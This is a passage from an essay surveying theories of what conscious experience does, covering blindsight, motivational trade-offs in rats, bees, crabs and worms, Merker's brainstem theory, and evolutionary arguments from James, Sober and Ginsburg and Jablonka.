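Morsella's theory might still survive. Helen presumably felt hungry, and she could feel her own movements and taste what she picked up. She may have lacked only the visual part of what the instrumental system normally contributes to experience. Morsella also limited his 2005 theory to humans, because only humans can say what they experience. But these replies also weaken the argument from blindsight, since human patients feel hunger and their own movements too. If that is enough for purposeful action in Helen, the patients' lack of visual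 experience can't explain why they would fail to seek food.

Helen could not say whether she saw anything, and some philosophers and scientists think that even human patients with blindsight may have some visual experience. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that these patients have severely degraded conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. Some patients report a vague feeling that something has moved or appeared. When researchers offer a scale with several grades of clarity instead of a choice between "seen" and "not seen", some patients report faint impressions that they would otherwise have denied.

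Azzopardi and Cowey tested a well-known patient with blindsight by asking whether a stimulus was present and by asking which of two periods had contained one. Reluctance to say "yes" should affect the first kind of answer much more than the second. After allowing for this, they found that he was still better at choosing between the two periods than at saying whether something was there. People with normal sight did not show this pattern when looking at faint stimuli. The result suggests that blindsight differs from ordinary weak vision, though it does not prove that the patient experienced nothing.

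Cowey and Stoerig ran a similar test on monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could still touch a light in the affected half of the visual field to earn a reward. When the researchers also let them signal that there was no light, they usually did so for the same kind of light. The natural interpretation is that the monkeys were reporting that they saw nothing, which would mean they had been using unseen lights to earn rewards. Phillips's explanation is also possible, since the monkeys may have seen something so unlike a normal light that they classed it as no light.

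If blindsight is weak conscious vision, Helen's success does not refute Morsella's theory, because she may have experienced enough to find her food. But then blindsight can't support the theory either, since it would not be a case of acting without visual experience.

### Hands that act on their own

Morsella also mentions alien hand syndrome, in which brain damage makes a person's hand seem to act on its own. The hand may pick up and use a tool, or tug at the person's clothes, while the person insists they didn't mean to do it. Morsella thinks the response systems have stopped communicating properly, so one controls the hand unrestrained by the others.

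However, people with the syndrome usually know what the hand is doing. They watch it and complain about it, and some hold it down with their other hand. They therefore experience both their intention and the movement that goes against it, yet the conflict continues. Morsella can accept this, because he holds that experience is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating action. But damaged connections between the areas that plan and restrain movement would explain the hand's movements just as well, without giving experience any role.

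## Does experience exist so that an animal can weigh its needs against each other?

Fitch and colleagues imagine an animal that is thirsty, hungry and threatened. Unlike someone struggling with an alien hand, who already has two definite movements to choose between, the animal first has to settle which need to act on. If it followed a fixed order of priority, such as escaping first, drinking second and eating last, it would never drink anywhere that smelled even faintly of predators. To do better, it needs some way to let a severe thirst outweigh a slight danger.

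### Pleasure as a common currency

Michel Cabanac argues that an animal can weigh thirst against fear because both are unpleasant, and it can compare how unpleasant they are. In his view, valence, the goodness or badness of a feeling, works like a common currency. An animal can weigh the pain of an injury against the pleasure of food, and it will give up more food to stop a worse injury because a worse injury hurts more.

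Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, review the experiments behind this idea. In an early one, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food ate larger meals less often. Later, Balasko and Cabanac deprived rats of water and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin in the liquid at the far end. The rats drank a little more with each rise in temperature or sweetness. The researchers could then predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness it had not yet experienced.

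The gradual change suggests that the animals were weighing their needs against each other. In much older experiments with electric shocks, by contrast, rats seemed to stop caring about food once the shocks reached a certain level.

Some made-up numbers show how a common scale would produce a gradual change. Suppose the first mouthful is worth 6 points of pleasure, each later mouthful is worth one point less, and the cold subtracts 2 points from each. The balance is 4 for the first mouthful, then 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the rat stops after four mouthfuls. If the cold subtracts 4 points, the rat takes only two. If the drink is also sweeter, so that the first mouthful is worth 8, the added pleasure offsets the added cold and the rat takes four again.

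Cabanac also drew on evidence that some kinds of brain stimulation remain rewarding however much an animal gets. Food, by contrast, loses its appeal once an animal is full, so this stimulation looks like a signal of reward in general. Cabanac and colleagues extended the approach to iguanas, goldfish and trout. They also gave people choices that set hunger, tiredness, cold or pain against one another, or against playing a video game or earning money. In their choices, people ranked all of these against each other, and Cabanac concluded that they did so by pleasure and displeasure.

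These findings are good evidence that animals and people can compare very different needs. The points in the example could be degrees of pleasure, but they could also be unfelt firing rates in some group of neurons. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, that Cabanac's proposal explains choices based on value without showing that each choice involves conscious pleasure.

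### A body that moves

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker explains why some animals would need to combine their needs with what they perceive. In 2005 he argued that movement makes the senses harder to use. When an animal turns its head, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes, much as it would if the surroundings had moved. The brain can predict this sweep from a copy of its own command to turn, and cancel it out. The animal then perceives a stable world with itself at the centre.

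Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, adds that an animal has to choose a target, an action and a need to satisfy, and that these choices depend on one another. Thirst makes a pool worth approaching, the pool's position determines which way to turn, and a rock face in between may make a more distant pool the better target. Separate systems could easily choose combinations that don't work, so Merker proposes that the brain brings the three choices together in one format. Closer to Truth's *Merker’s Midbrain-Centered Reality Space* summarises the task as matching needs to opportunities in a moving body.

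Merker places this system in the upper brainstem, in a region that runs from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the structures just above it. The cerebral hemispheres process much information at once, but a body can do only a few things at a time. The brainstem system turns the results into a sequence just before the final control of movement. The cortex makes experience richer but does not create it. In this theory, experience depends on how the parts are arranged, not on how complex they are. Merker sees no reason to think that a box jellyfish, which steers with four semi-independent pacemakers, experiences anything.

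The theory covers conflicts between sensory signals, plans and needs, but it doesn't have to treat them all alike. The brain corrects for a turn of the head without our noticing, just as it combines sight and sound when we watch a ventriloquist. If experience has a role, it is more likely to be matching the corrected picture to the animal's needs.

Merker based the location partly on operations by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. They treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, and talked to their patients while operating. In 1954 they reviewed 750 of these operations and reported that removing the tissue never interrupted a patient's consciousness. When they stimulated the cortex electrically, they sometimes accidentally set off seizures of every kind except the full pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person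 stares blankly and loses consciousness for a few seconds. Jasper and another colleague produced that pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex.

Penfield and Jasper's patients all kept a good deal of cortex, so the operations show only that people can lose any one of the removed pieces and stay conscious. Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex. This is plausible, but it means that brain damage in adults can't easily show whether the cortex or the brainstem is responsible for consciousness.

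### Children born without most of the cortex

Children with hydranencephaly, a rare developmental disorder, provide a more direct test because they are born with little or no cortex. Doctors often classify them as being in an unconscious vegetative state. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, Merker joined five families with such children at Disney World in 2004 and observed the children for a week. They giggled, for example, and he concluded that they were conscious. He also points out that other mammals still pursue goals after researchers remove their cortex.

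Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. A person in a vegetative state can be awake with their eyes open and, as far as anyone can tell, experience nothing. Giggling at appropriate moments shows more than wakefulness, but the brainstem might produce it without any feeling of amusement.

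Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* explains that by "primary consciousness" Merker means an ability to integrate sensations with immediate goals and feelings to guide behaviour. A child who does this has primary consciousness by definition, but showing that there is something it is like to be that child requires a further argument. The children cannot tell us whether they experience anything, so their behaviour is the only evidence, as it is for any young baby.

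Two other explanations are hard to exclude. Some of these children have remnants of cortex, which might contribute. In a brain that develops without a cortex, the brainstem may also take on functions it doesn't have in other people. Neither possibility makes it safe to assume that the children feel nothing. If Merker is right, according to Science News, doctors can no longer assume that these children don't need pain relief during invasive procedures.

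Even if the children are conscious, that shows only where experience can arise, not what it does. The brainstem might match needs to targets and also produce experience without using that experience to do the matching.

### An interface in the insect brain

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, extend Merker's argument to insects. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, save energy and decide when to go home. A flower's value depends on whether she or her colony is hungry, and she gets the full benefit only when she returns to the hive.

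Klein and Barron propose that a system they call a phenomenal interface combines what the bee senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things in a common framework. For each action she could take, it lists the expected benefits for each goal separately.

In insects, two connected brain structures do this. The central complex corrects for the insect's turns to keep it on course. The mushroom bodies learn what things are worth, but the insect's response also depends on its current state, so a smell associated with food attracts a fly only if the fly is hungry. According to Klein and Barron, these structures together represent the world from the insect's position, with some things in it as good and others as bad. They think a simple form of experience would have this kind of structure.

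Fitch and colleagues describe the interface as a common currency, but Klein and Barron doubt that a simple weighted sum can turn every benefit into a single number. Suppose a bee can make one of three trips:

| Trip | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar only | 10 | 0 |
| Pollen only | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

If nectar has weight w and pollen has weight 1 − w, the trips score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two scores at least 5, so the mixed trip never wins. Yet it is the best choice for a colony that urgently needs some of each food. A more complicated rule can select it, for instance one that scores each trip by the food it supplies less of. That rule also produces a single number, so the example counts against simple addition but not against every common scale.

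More importantly for the idea of an arbiter, Klein and Barron place the choice between actions after the conscious stage. The interface works out what each action is worth, and other processes then choose, perhaps by simple rules such as continuing with the present action unless there is a strong reason to stop. In Earl's theory and passive frame theory, experience also supplies information for a decision that something else makes.

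Klein and Barron assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is enough for consciousness and then try to describe what such structures do, without claiming to solve the hard problem. They compare this approach to Thomas Hunt Morgan's early work in genetics. Morgan assumed that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance and made progress before anyone knew how they carried it.

The comparison is fair as a defence of the research, but it means the theory cannot serve as evidence that insects feel anything. Klein and Barron exclude robot vacuum cleaners, which also move about and track their location, arguing that a system has to solve these problems in the right way. They admit that nobody yet knows exactly what the right way is.

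### What a feeling adds to a signal

In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) argue that the basis of all consciousness is feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, which arise when the body departs from its normal balance. They trace the character of these feelings to the nerves involved. Most nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs have little or no myelin, the insulation that makes other fibres fast and precise. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore influence them along their length, and they carry slow, continuous signals that vary in strength. Feeling ill during an infection is similar, in that it lasts as long as the infection and worsens with it.

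Singer and Damasio argue that an animal must be conscious of such feelings for them to guide what it does. One of their own examples raises a difficulty for this argument. An organ in the brain detects how much salt is in the blood and, through the hypothalamus, makes the kidneys adjust the body's fluids. This keeps the body in balance, even though people don't feel their kidneys adjusting.

They could reply that the kidneys can adjust without dealing with the outside world, whereas an animal that needs water has to go and find it. This reply resembles Morsella's account of response systems, and it explains why information about a lack of water should reach the systems that plan movement, but not why that information has to be felt.

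In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) suggest that feelings evolved as a rough private guide to an animal's chances of leaving descendants, which it cannot calculate. On their account, injury hurts and sugar tastes good because, over many generations, animals that avoided injury and sought sugar left more descendants.

One argument that the unpleasantness of pain affects behavior comes from pain asymbolia, a condition caused by brain damage. People with this condition can tell that they are injured and where, but they don't mind. They show no distress and don't protect themselves, even from lasting harm. Detecting damage is therefore not enough to make a person act on it. But the brain damage disrupts both the experience of unpleasantness and the processing that gives pain its importance, so we can't tell from this condition which of the two normally makes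 people protect themselves.

Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle send the same signals. Their main reply is that feelings have since become goals in themselves. People eat sugar when they don't need energy and go bungee jumping for the thrill, seeking the experience rather than whatever it originally indicated. The researchers argue that the experience therefore isn't a mere by-product, because we can't explain the behaviour without mentioning it.

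This describes human motives well. But a signal can become a goal without being felt. A learning system that finds a way to set off its reward signal directly may pursue the signal and neglect what it was supposed to indicate. The rewarding brain stimulation in Cabanac's argument might work like this whether or not the animal enjoys it. People do say that they want the thrill itself, but Moncoucy and colleagues still have to show that the felt thrill moves people, and not just the brain's reward signal.

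Nicholas Humphrey, who studied the monkey Helen, thinks experience exists to make what happens to an animal matter to it. As Fitch and colleagues summarise the theory, sensations began as bodily responses to stimuli, and evolution then moved these responses inside the brain. If they did not matter to the animal, it could easily ignore them. But "matter" could mean strongly influence behaviour, which an unfelt signal can also do, or it could mean feel important, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

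Humphrey thinks only birds and mammals have this kind of experience, but Klein and Barron attribute experience to insects. If Humphrey is right and insects weigh their needs flexibly, then weighing needs does not require experience.

### Crabs, bees and worms

Hermit crabs live in empty shells and choose them carefully, taking account of a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, and of which predators are about. Robert Elwood and colleagues gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave, but it took a higher voltage to drive them out of a shell they preferred, or out of any shell when they could smell a predator. After being shocked, crabs tended their wounds and inspected their shells, and for the next 24 hours they were more likely to investigate other shells and move into them.

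A simple reflex to escape the shock would not depend on the quality of the shell. A crab seems to combine what it has seen, felt and remembered about a shell into an overall assessment, and to weigh the shock against it.

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders at room temperature and feeders where a bee had to sit on an unpleasantly hot surface to drink. The bees' choices depended on how much the feeders differed in sugar.

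| Sugar at the hot feeders | What the bees did |
|---|---|
| The same as at the cool ones | Nearly all chose the cool feeders |
| Somewhat more | Some chose heat and more sugar, others chose the cool feeders |
| Much more | Most put up with the heat |

The bees chose before landing, when they could neither feel the heat nor taste the sugar, so they must have used what they had learned. In a follow-up with only ten bees, all the feeders were empty during the test, and the bees still landed in the same pattern. This rules out a direct contest between signals from the feet and signals from the mouth. Brown and Birch warn that some of the animal experiments have not been extensively replicated, and that no single one should be given too much weight.

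The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. Researchers put a harmful barrier of copper or fructose between the worm and diacetyl, a smell that usually means food. Worms are more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they have not eaten for a few hours.

Brown and Birch explain how the worm does this. One pair of neurons detects diacetyl and makes the worm more likely to go forward, while another detects fructose and makes it more likely to turn back. A later neuron in effect adds up their signals. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the signal from the fructose detectors, but hunger suppresses this loop. For example, if the smell counts for 6 and the fructose for 8, the worm turns back, but if hunger reduces the fructose signal to 4, it crosses.

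This is much the same calculation as in the example of the thirsty rat. In some cases, a circuit of only three neurons is enough to make the choice. So it seems that an animal can weigh a benefit against a harm, and take its own hunger into account, by a process that hardly anyone would expect to involve feeling.

### From weighing to feeling

Fitch and colleagues note that even bacteria, which are simpler than the worm, make simple trade-offs as they move towards or away from chemicals. Brown and Birch give the example of parasitic wasps, which have to decide how long to keep laying eggs in one patch before looking for another. Some seem to follow an inherited rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have found. The rule works well on average, and the wasp doesn't have to feel that one patch is better than another to follow it.

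Brown and Birch reply that the kind of trade-off matters. The worm responds directly to chemicals and shows no sign of representing the food that the smell indicates. Bees and crabs appear to represent feeders and shells as things in the world, and to combine information from different senses and times. Brown and Birch think this makes it more likely that bees and crabs feel something, though they do not rule out that the worm does too. But richer representations are not obviously felt, so anyone who draws this inference needs a reason to think that they are.

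They list seven ways an animal might make a trade-off. The table applies them to a bee choosing between a hot feeder with more sugar and a cool one with less.

| Mechanism | How the bee would choose | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers the remembered heat and sweetness along with other information | Yes |
| Automatic competition between feelings | It feels or recalls both, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
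| Capture of attention | The two compete unconsciously, and only the winner becomes a feeling, which drives the bee | Yes |
| Habit learned through feeling | Earlier pleasure and pain have trained it to land on one of them | Yes, during learning |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt drives suppress one another until one wins | No |
| Habit learned without feeling | An unfelt reward signal has trained it | No |
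| Fixed rule | It follows an inherited rule that responds to particular cues | No |

Brown and Birch drew up this list to decide which animals feel, but it also helps in deciding what feelings do. Feelings settle the conflict at the time of the choice only in the first two mechanisms. If one drive captures attention, the conflict is settled before the animal feels anything. So even proof that bees feel pain when they make trade-offs would not show that feeling pain is how they weigh their options. The results with empty feeders show that the bees had learned something, but they are equally consistent with a habit learned through feeling and one learned without it.

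Pain can also make it harder to weigh needs against each other. Someone who has just stubbed a toe may struggle to think about anything else, including the appointment they are late for. In experiments, pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at judging whether a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and put too much weight on stopping present pain relative to avoiding future pain. If experience exists to help an animal weigh its needs, it does so poorly when pain is strong.

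Brown and Birch suggest that feelings may belong to an older way of making decisions, one that drives the animal to act rather than helping it think. Worsening cold takes over the animal's attention and drives it out of the tunnel. Mikhalevich describes theories on which valence "either compels or advises" an animal to choose the best action. Cabanac's idea of a currency fits advice better, while the effects of severe pain look more like compulsion. An animal compelled by its feelings can still balance its needs sensibly, but it does so because the stronger impulse wins, and the nematode's neurons can produce a balance in the same way.

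The best evidence would come from comparing trade-offs that people make consciously with ones they make unconsciously. Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has tried this. The experiments with hidden coins come fairly close. People squeezed harder for a pound they hadn't consciously seen, but they were conscious of the effort. To test a fully unconscious trade-off, researchers would have to hide the discomfort as well as the reward, and they disagree about whether an unconscious feeling of discomfort is possible.

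For now, Brown and Birch consider trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees to be some evidence of feeling, but far from conclusive. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels-Jungius and colleagues (2025) similarly caution that none of several other lines of research on insects demonstrates consciousness by itself. Both groups think the case becomes stronger when different kinds of evidence agree.

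Brown and Birch also propose looking for changes in the rate at which animals exchange one thing for another. If present pain draws more attention than remembered pain, a bee sitting on a hot surface should need more sugar to put up with it than a bee deciding from memory. They don't expect this always to hold, because people sometimes choose more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later. Finding the difference would help distinguish decisions that depend on attention from those that depend on memory. To show that the bee felt the heat, researchers would also have to rule out an unfelt warning signal that is stronger while the surface is hot.

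## Can evolutionary reasoning show that experience itself was selected?

Even if researchers ruled out an unfelt warning signal and showed that bees feel the heat of a feeder while weighing it against the sugar, they still wouldn't know why bees feel it. Feeling the heat may have helped bees choose well, so that their colonies left more descendants. Or only the choices may have mattered, and the feeling spread because the brains that made good choices also happened to produce it. Either history would result in the same bees, but the arbiter theories are right only if the first is true, because according to them experience evolved for what it does.

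### Selection of a trait and selection for it

*From Toys to Games* describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober uses to explain the difference. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and four platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls will get there. But they get through because they are small, so a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would get stuck.

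*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines the evolutionary versions of this distinction. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait only when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. In the toy, there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones.

Experience may accompany good arbitration between the senses without contributing to it, as when a sieve lets through only small balls and all the small balls happen to be green. If every animal that settles conflicts between its senses well also has experience, animals with experience will do better on average, whether or not the experience helps them. There would then be selection of experience, because it accompanies arbitration, but selection for arbitration, because arbitration is what helps the animals.

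Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replies that biologists routinely separate traits that evolved because they were useful from traits that were merely correlated with useful ones. If only small balls fit through a set of holes, and every small ball is green, the balls still get through because they are small, not because they are green. Similarly, there can be a fact about whether experience itself helped animals, even if no animal has ever settled conflicts in the relevant way without it.

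Finding out whether experience itself was selected is much harder than finding out whether the toy sorts balls by size or colour. We can test the toy by dropping in a small red ball and watching what happens, but nobody can run a similar test with a bee that lacks experience.

The distinction would not apply if experience were identical to a certain way of combining information, as supporters of integrated information theory believe, because the two would then be a single trait. But neither evolutionary history nor the animat simulations can show that they are identical.

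By-products are common in evolution. Dessalles and Zalla give the example of the human chin, which appeared as the face and jaw became smaller. Mikhalevich, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, warns against calling a trait a by-product just because every other explanation has failed. To show that the chin is a by-product, biologists have to explain both why smaller jaws spread and how a shrinking jaw produces a chin. Someone who thinks experience is a by-product of arbitration likewise has to explain why arbitrating brains produce it. Nobody has done so, but that doesn't show that experience was selected.

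### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Epiphenomenalists believe that brain processes cause experience and that experience itself causes nothing. In 1890 the psychologist William James argued against them from the fact that feelings suit their causes remarkably well. Robinson (2014), in *James’s Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Things that harm an animal mostly feel unpleasant to it, and things that benefit it mostly feel pleasant.
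2. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If feelings do affect behaviour, natural selection explains it.
4. The view that feelings affect behaviour is therefore better than the view that they don't.

James supports the third step by imagining an animal that enjoys suffocating. If the enjoyment made it keep its head under water, it would live for "four or five minutes". Animals whose feelings better matched what was good or bad for them would survive and pass those feelings on. If feelings had no effect on behavior, animals might find burning delightful and breathing agonizing, yet still avoid fire and keep breathing. James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved things that are not vital or that not everyone experiences.

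Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, contrasts James's argument with a blunter one by the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper reasoned that experience must be useful because it evolved, and useless features do not evolve. The chin is a counterexample, since it evolved without being useful. James can accept that experience might also have been a by-product, because he argues only that a useless by-product would be unlikely to match an animal's needs so well.

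Mørch also considers whether the match could be luck. Pain and pleasure could just as easily have been the other way round, or pain could have gone with something harmless, such as background noise, so the arrangement we find is unlikely to arise by chance. The match also can't be explained the way some people explain the physical constants that make life possible, by saying that otherwise nobody would be here to ask about them. If feelings did nothing, creatures with badly matched feelings would survive perfectly well and could ask the same question.

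### The epiphenomenalist's reply

Epiphenomenalists can reject the second step. Suppose the brain state that makes an animal pull away from fire also produces an unpleasant feeling. Natural selection favours animals in which fire triggers this state, and the unpleasantness comes with it. Selection then explains the match between harm and unpleasantness, even though the feeling has no effects.

This seems only to move the coincidence, because one can still ask why the brain state that causes withdrawal should feel unpleasant. But Robinson and the philosopher Joseph Corabi point out that James's side faces a similar question. The table shows what fire would come to feel like under four arrangements. In all of them, natural selection favours animals that avoid fire.

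| Do feelings affect behaviour? | How feelings and behaviour are connected | How fire comes to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unpleasant feelings repel and pleasant ones attract | Unpleasant |
| Yes | Pleasant feelings repel and unpleasant ones attract | Pleasant |
| No | Brain states that cause withdrawal produce unpleasant feelings | Unpleasant |
| No | Brain states that cause withdrawal produce pleasant feelings | Pleasant |

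In the second row, only animals that found fire pleasant would keep away from it. So the claim that feelings affect behaviour does not by itself predict the match. James also has to assume that unpleasant feelings repel, and the epiphenomenalist can make an equally specific assumption about brain states.

Robinson argues that the problem remains even if feelings are physical states of the brain, as physicalists think. Suppose unpleasantness is a kind of neural activity that makes animals withdraw. Robinson says this would be a discovery, so we can make sense of its having turned out otherwise. As far as we can tell in advance, the same activity could have been pleasure, with the brain working exactly as it does now. Physicalists can say that identities don't need explaining, since nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. According to Mørch, Robinson answers that identities between feelings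 and brain states remain puzzling in a way that this one does not. Many physicalists accept that they seem puzzling and try to explain why they only seem so.

A physicalist could also define pain as whatever makes creatures avoid damage, which would make the match true by definition. But James was asking about how pain feels, and most people seem able to think about that separately from what pain makes them do.

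Robinson and Corabi disagree about how to state the evidence. Corabi wants it in as much detail as possible, such as the exact feeling that goes with a particular kind of cut and the movement that follows. Robinson thinks this is a mistake, because natural selection would explain only the general pattern. Once a cut feels unpleasant enough to make an animal avoid it, selection has little further effect on exactly how it feels. Robinson does not think James refuted epiphenomenalism, but he thinks epiphenomenalists still have to explain the match or show that their opponents can't.

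Mørch tries to break the tie by arguing that the second row of the table is not a real possibility. On this view, pain makes creatures try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, although they may have other motives for putting up with it. Mørch imagines Maya, who grew up isolated and unable to feel pain. Maya knows that pain goes with certain bodily states, but not that people avoid it. A cure lets her feel pain, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that anyone who felt the same would try to avoid it. If so, James does not need a separate law specifying that pain leads to avoidance rather than pursuit, while epiphenomenalists still need a law to connect brain states with the right feelings.

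Maya might instead be relying on an association that she was born with. Mørch replies that we can imagine our other deep expectations failing, such as that objects don't affect one another at a distance, but we can't imagine the awfulness of pain, by itself, attracting someone. But Maya probably also pulls her foot back and feels an urge to do so. She may base her prediction on the urge, which could come from the same brain state as the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism replies more generally that it is never obvious what causes what, since cartoons are full of causal illusions. Mørch's view is a reasonable way to complete James's argument, but it relies on an intuition that an epiphenomenalist can reject.

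James's argument makes it unlikely that feelings are attached to brain processes at random. Unpleasantness must be closely connected with whatever mechanism makes animals avoid harm, even if it is only an effect of that mechanism. But this gives the arbiter theories limited support. The argument is about pleasure and pain, and Mørch notes that colours do not obviously push people to do anything, so it doesn't support the claim that experience settles disagreements between sight and hearing. Nor does it depend on any conflict, since an animal that only ever had one need at a time would benefit just as much from finding fire unpleasant.

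### Learning as a sign of experience

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka instead look for an ability that requires a whole set of capacities associated with consciousness, and then ask when that ability evolved. They propose a kind of learning.

In associative learning, an animal connects a signal with something good or bad, such as a buzzer with food, or its own action with a result, such as pressing a lever with getting food. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) calls this learning unlimited when the number of possible connections is practically endless. Unlimited learning requires animals to learn about combinations of features. If an animal can distinguish ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures but learns about each feature separately, it has 30 possible signals. If it can learn that only one combination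 of colour, shape and texture means food, it has 1,000.

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes this kind of learning as a marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. *How to Live in the Moment* (De Weerd and Dung, 2025) explains the reasoning. Researchers disagree about what consciousness is, but they might agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for it. The list includes combining information from different senses, evaluating things as good or bad, and representing things in the world. Unlimited associative learning needs everything on the list, so an animal that learns this way should be conscious.

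Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute this kind of learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees) and cephalopods (such as octopuses). They date its origin to the Cambrian period, when animals diversified rapidly between about 540 and 520 million years ago. Early vertebrates and arthropods were already living then, and according to de Weerd and Dung, some fossil brains of Cambrian arthropods resemble those of living crabs and spiders in size and structure. This suggests that if modern arthropods are conscious, consciousness in that group is more than 500 million years old, but the fossils cannot show whether modern arthropods are conscious.

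Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, propose another sign of consciousness in the Cambrian. Once animals could recognise and evaluate complex patterns, their choices of prey and mates would have influenced how other animals evolved. The results would include intricate patterns of appearance and behaviour, which Jablonka and Ginsburg think could not have existed before consciousness. But a predator that recognised a pattern without experiencing it would put the same selection pressure on its prey.

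The link between learning and consciousness has had critics for more than a century. The physiologist Albrecht Bethe thought memory would be evidence of consciousness in insects but denied that they had memory. The psychiatrist Auguste Forel found plenty of memory in insects but warned that it was not enough to show consciousness. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka and colleagues agree with Forel, at least about basic associative learning. They also point out that learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape harm after failing to avoid it, looks like despair but does not require a connected brain. It can occur in decapitated cockroaches and in rats with severed spines.

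Ginsburg and Jablonka can accept all of this, since they don't regard basic learning as a sign of consciousness either. According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their 2019 book, they know how much people can learn unconsciously. For example, people can learn to fear pictures they don't consciously see. Most attempts to teach people to win money from hidden symbols have failed, which suggests that awareness matters more for some kinds of learning. But that evidence concerns access and doesn't show that every animal needs experience for the kinds of learning that people find hard without awareness.

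*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) objects that nobody has shown that even unlimited associative learning requires feeling. In one experiment cited in support of the theory, octopuses received electric shocks when they attacked a red ball. They learned to leave it alone but still approached white balls of the same shape. Researchers who studied the circuit behind this learning found that a simple model in which signals flow only forwards fitted their results. According to integrated information theory, such a network would have no experience. The experiment is also a weak example of learning about combinations, because an octopus could pass the test by noticing only the ball's brightness.

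Unlimited associative learning, Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposed marker of consciousness, is relevant to the arbiter theories because two of the capacities it requires, joining the senses and evaluating things, are ones those theories attribute to experience. Mikhalevich objects that Ginsburg and Jablonka rely on global workspace theory to explain why such capacities involve consciousness, and so face that theory's difficulty in explaining why access to information would involve experience. Even if every animal with unlimited associative learning has experience, selection could have favoured the learning, and experience could have spread only because it accompanied the learning.

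### Three difficulties for evolutionary accounts

Mikhalevich thinks such accounts face difficulties with how researchers explain evolution, how they measure consciousness and how they divide animals into traits.

The first difficulty comes partly from adaptationism, the tendency to treat natural selection as the main cause of evolution and adaptive explanations as the only real ones. Biologists sometimes have good reason to think a trait is useful before they know what it does. For example, an organ that is complex and takes a lot of energy to maintain would probably have disappeared if it did nothing. But Mikhalevich says there is no independent evidence yet that consciousness is complex or takes a lot of energy to maintain. People may assume it is complex because they value it highly, or because the brain processes that go with it are complex. This weakens Earl's argument that consciousness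 has a function, because he infers the function from its complexity.

A related mistake is to treat evolution as progress towards human beings. Biologists long thought bird brains were too small and too different from ours for sophisticated thought, but studies of crows and parrots changed their minds. They now compare one region of a bird's brain with the mammalian prefrontal cortex because the two have similar functions, although they evolved separately. A theorist who looks only for the human form of arbitration could similarly overlook experience in other animals.

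The second difficulty is that researchers don't agree on how to tell which animals are conscious. If they knew what experience was for, they could look for it in animals that had faced the relevant problems. But to find out what it is for, they need to compare conscious animals with unconscious ones, which requires already being able to tell them apart.

Mikhalevich illustrates the problem with a simple circuit in snails and slugs that labels what the animal senses as rewarding or harmful. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt doubt that the circuit has enough neurons to produce feelings. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that evaluations become feelings when an animal can learn freely from the results of its own actions, and to Mikhalevich the circuit seems to meet this condition. They disagree about what would count as evidence, so more facts about snails may not settle the question. The neuroscientist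 Anil Seth is more hopeful, because physicists who faced a similar problem with temperature improved their thermometers and their concept of temperature together.

The third difficulty is deciding what counts as a single trait. Many theorists who connect consciousness with needs say that natural selection favoured valence. Mikhalevich asks whether selection for valence would also be selection for experience. On one account, valence is a quality of experience, so it is always felt. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends another account, in which valence represents how valuable something is and can occur without being felt.

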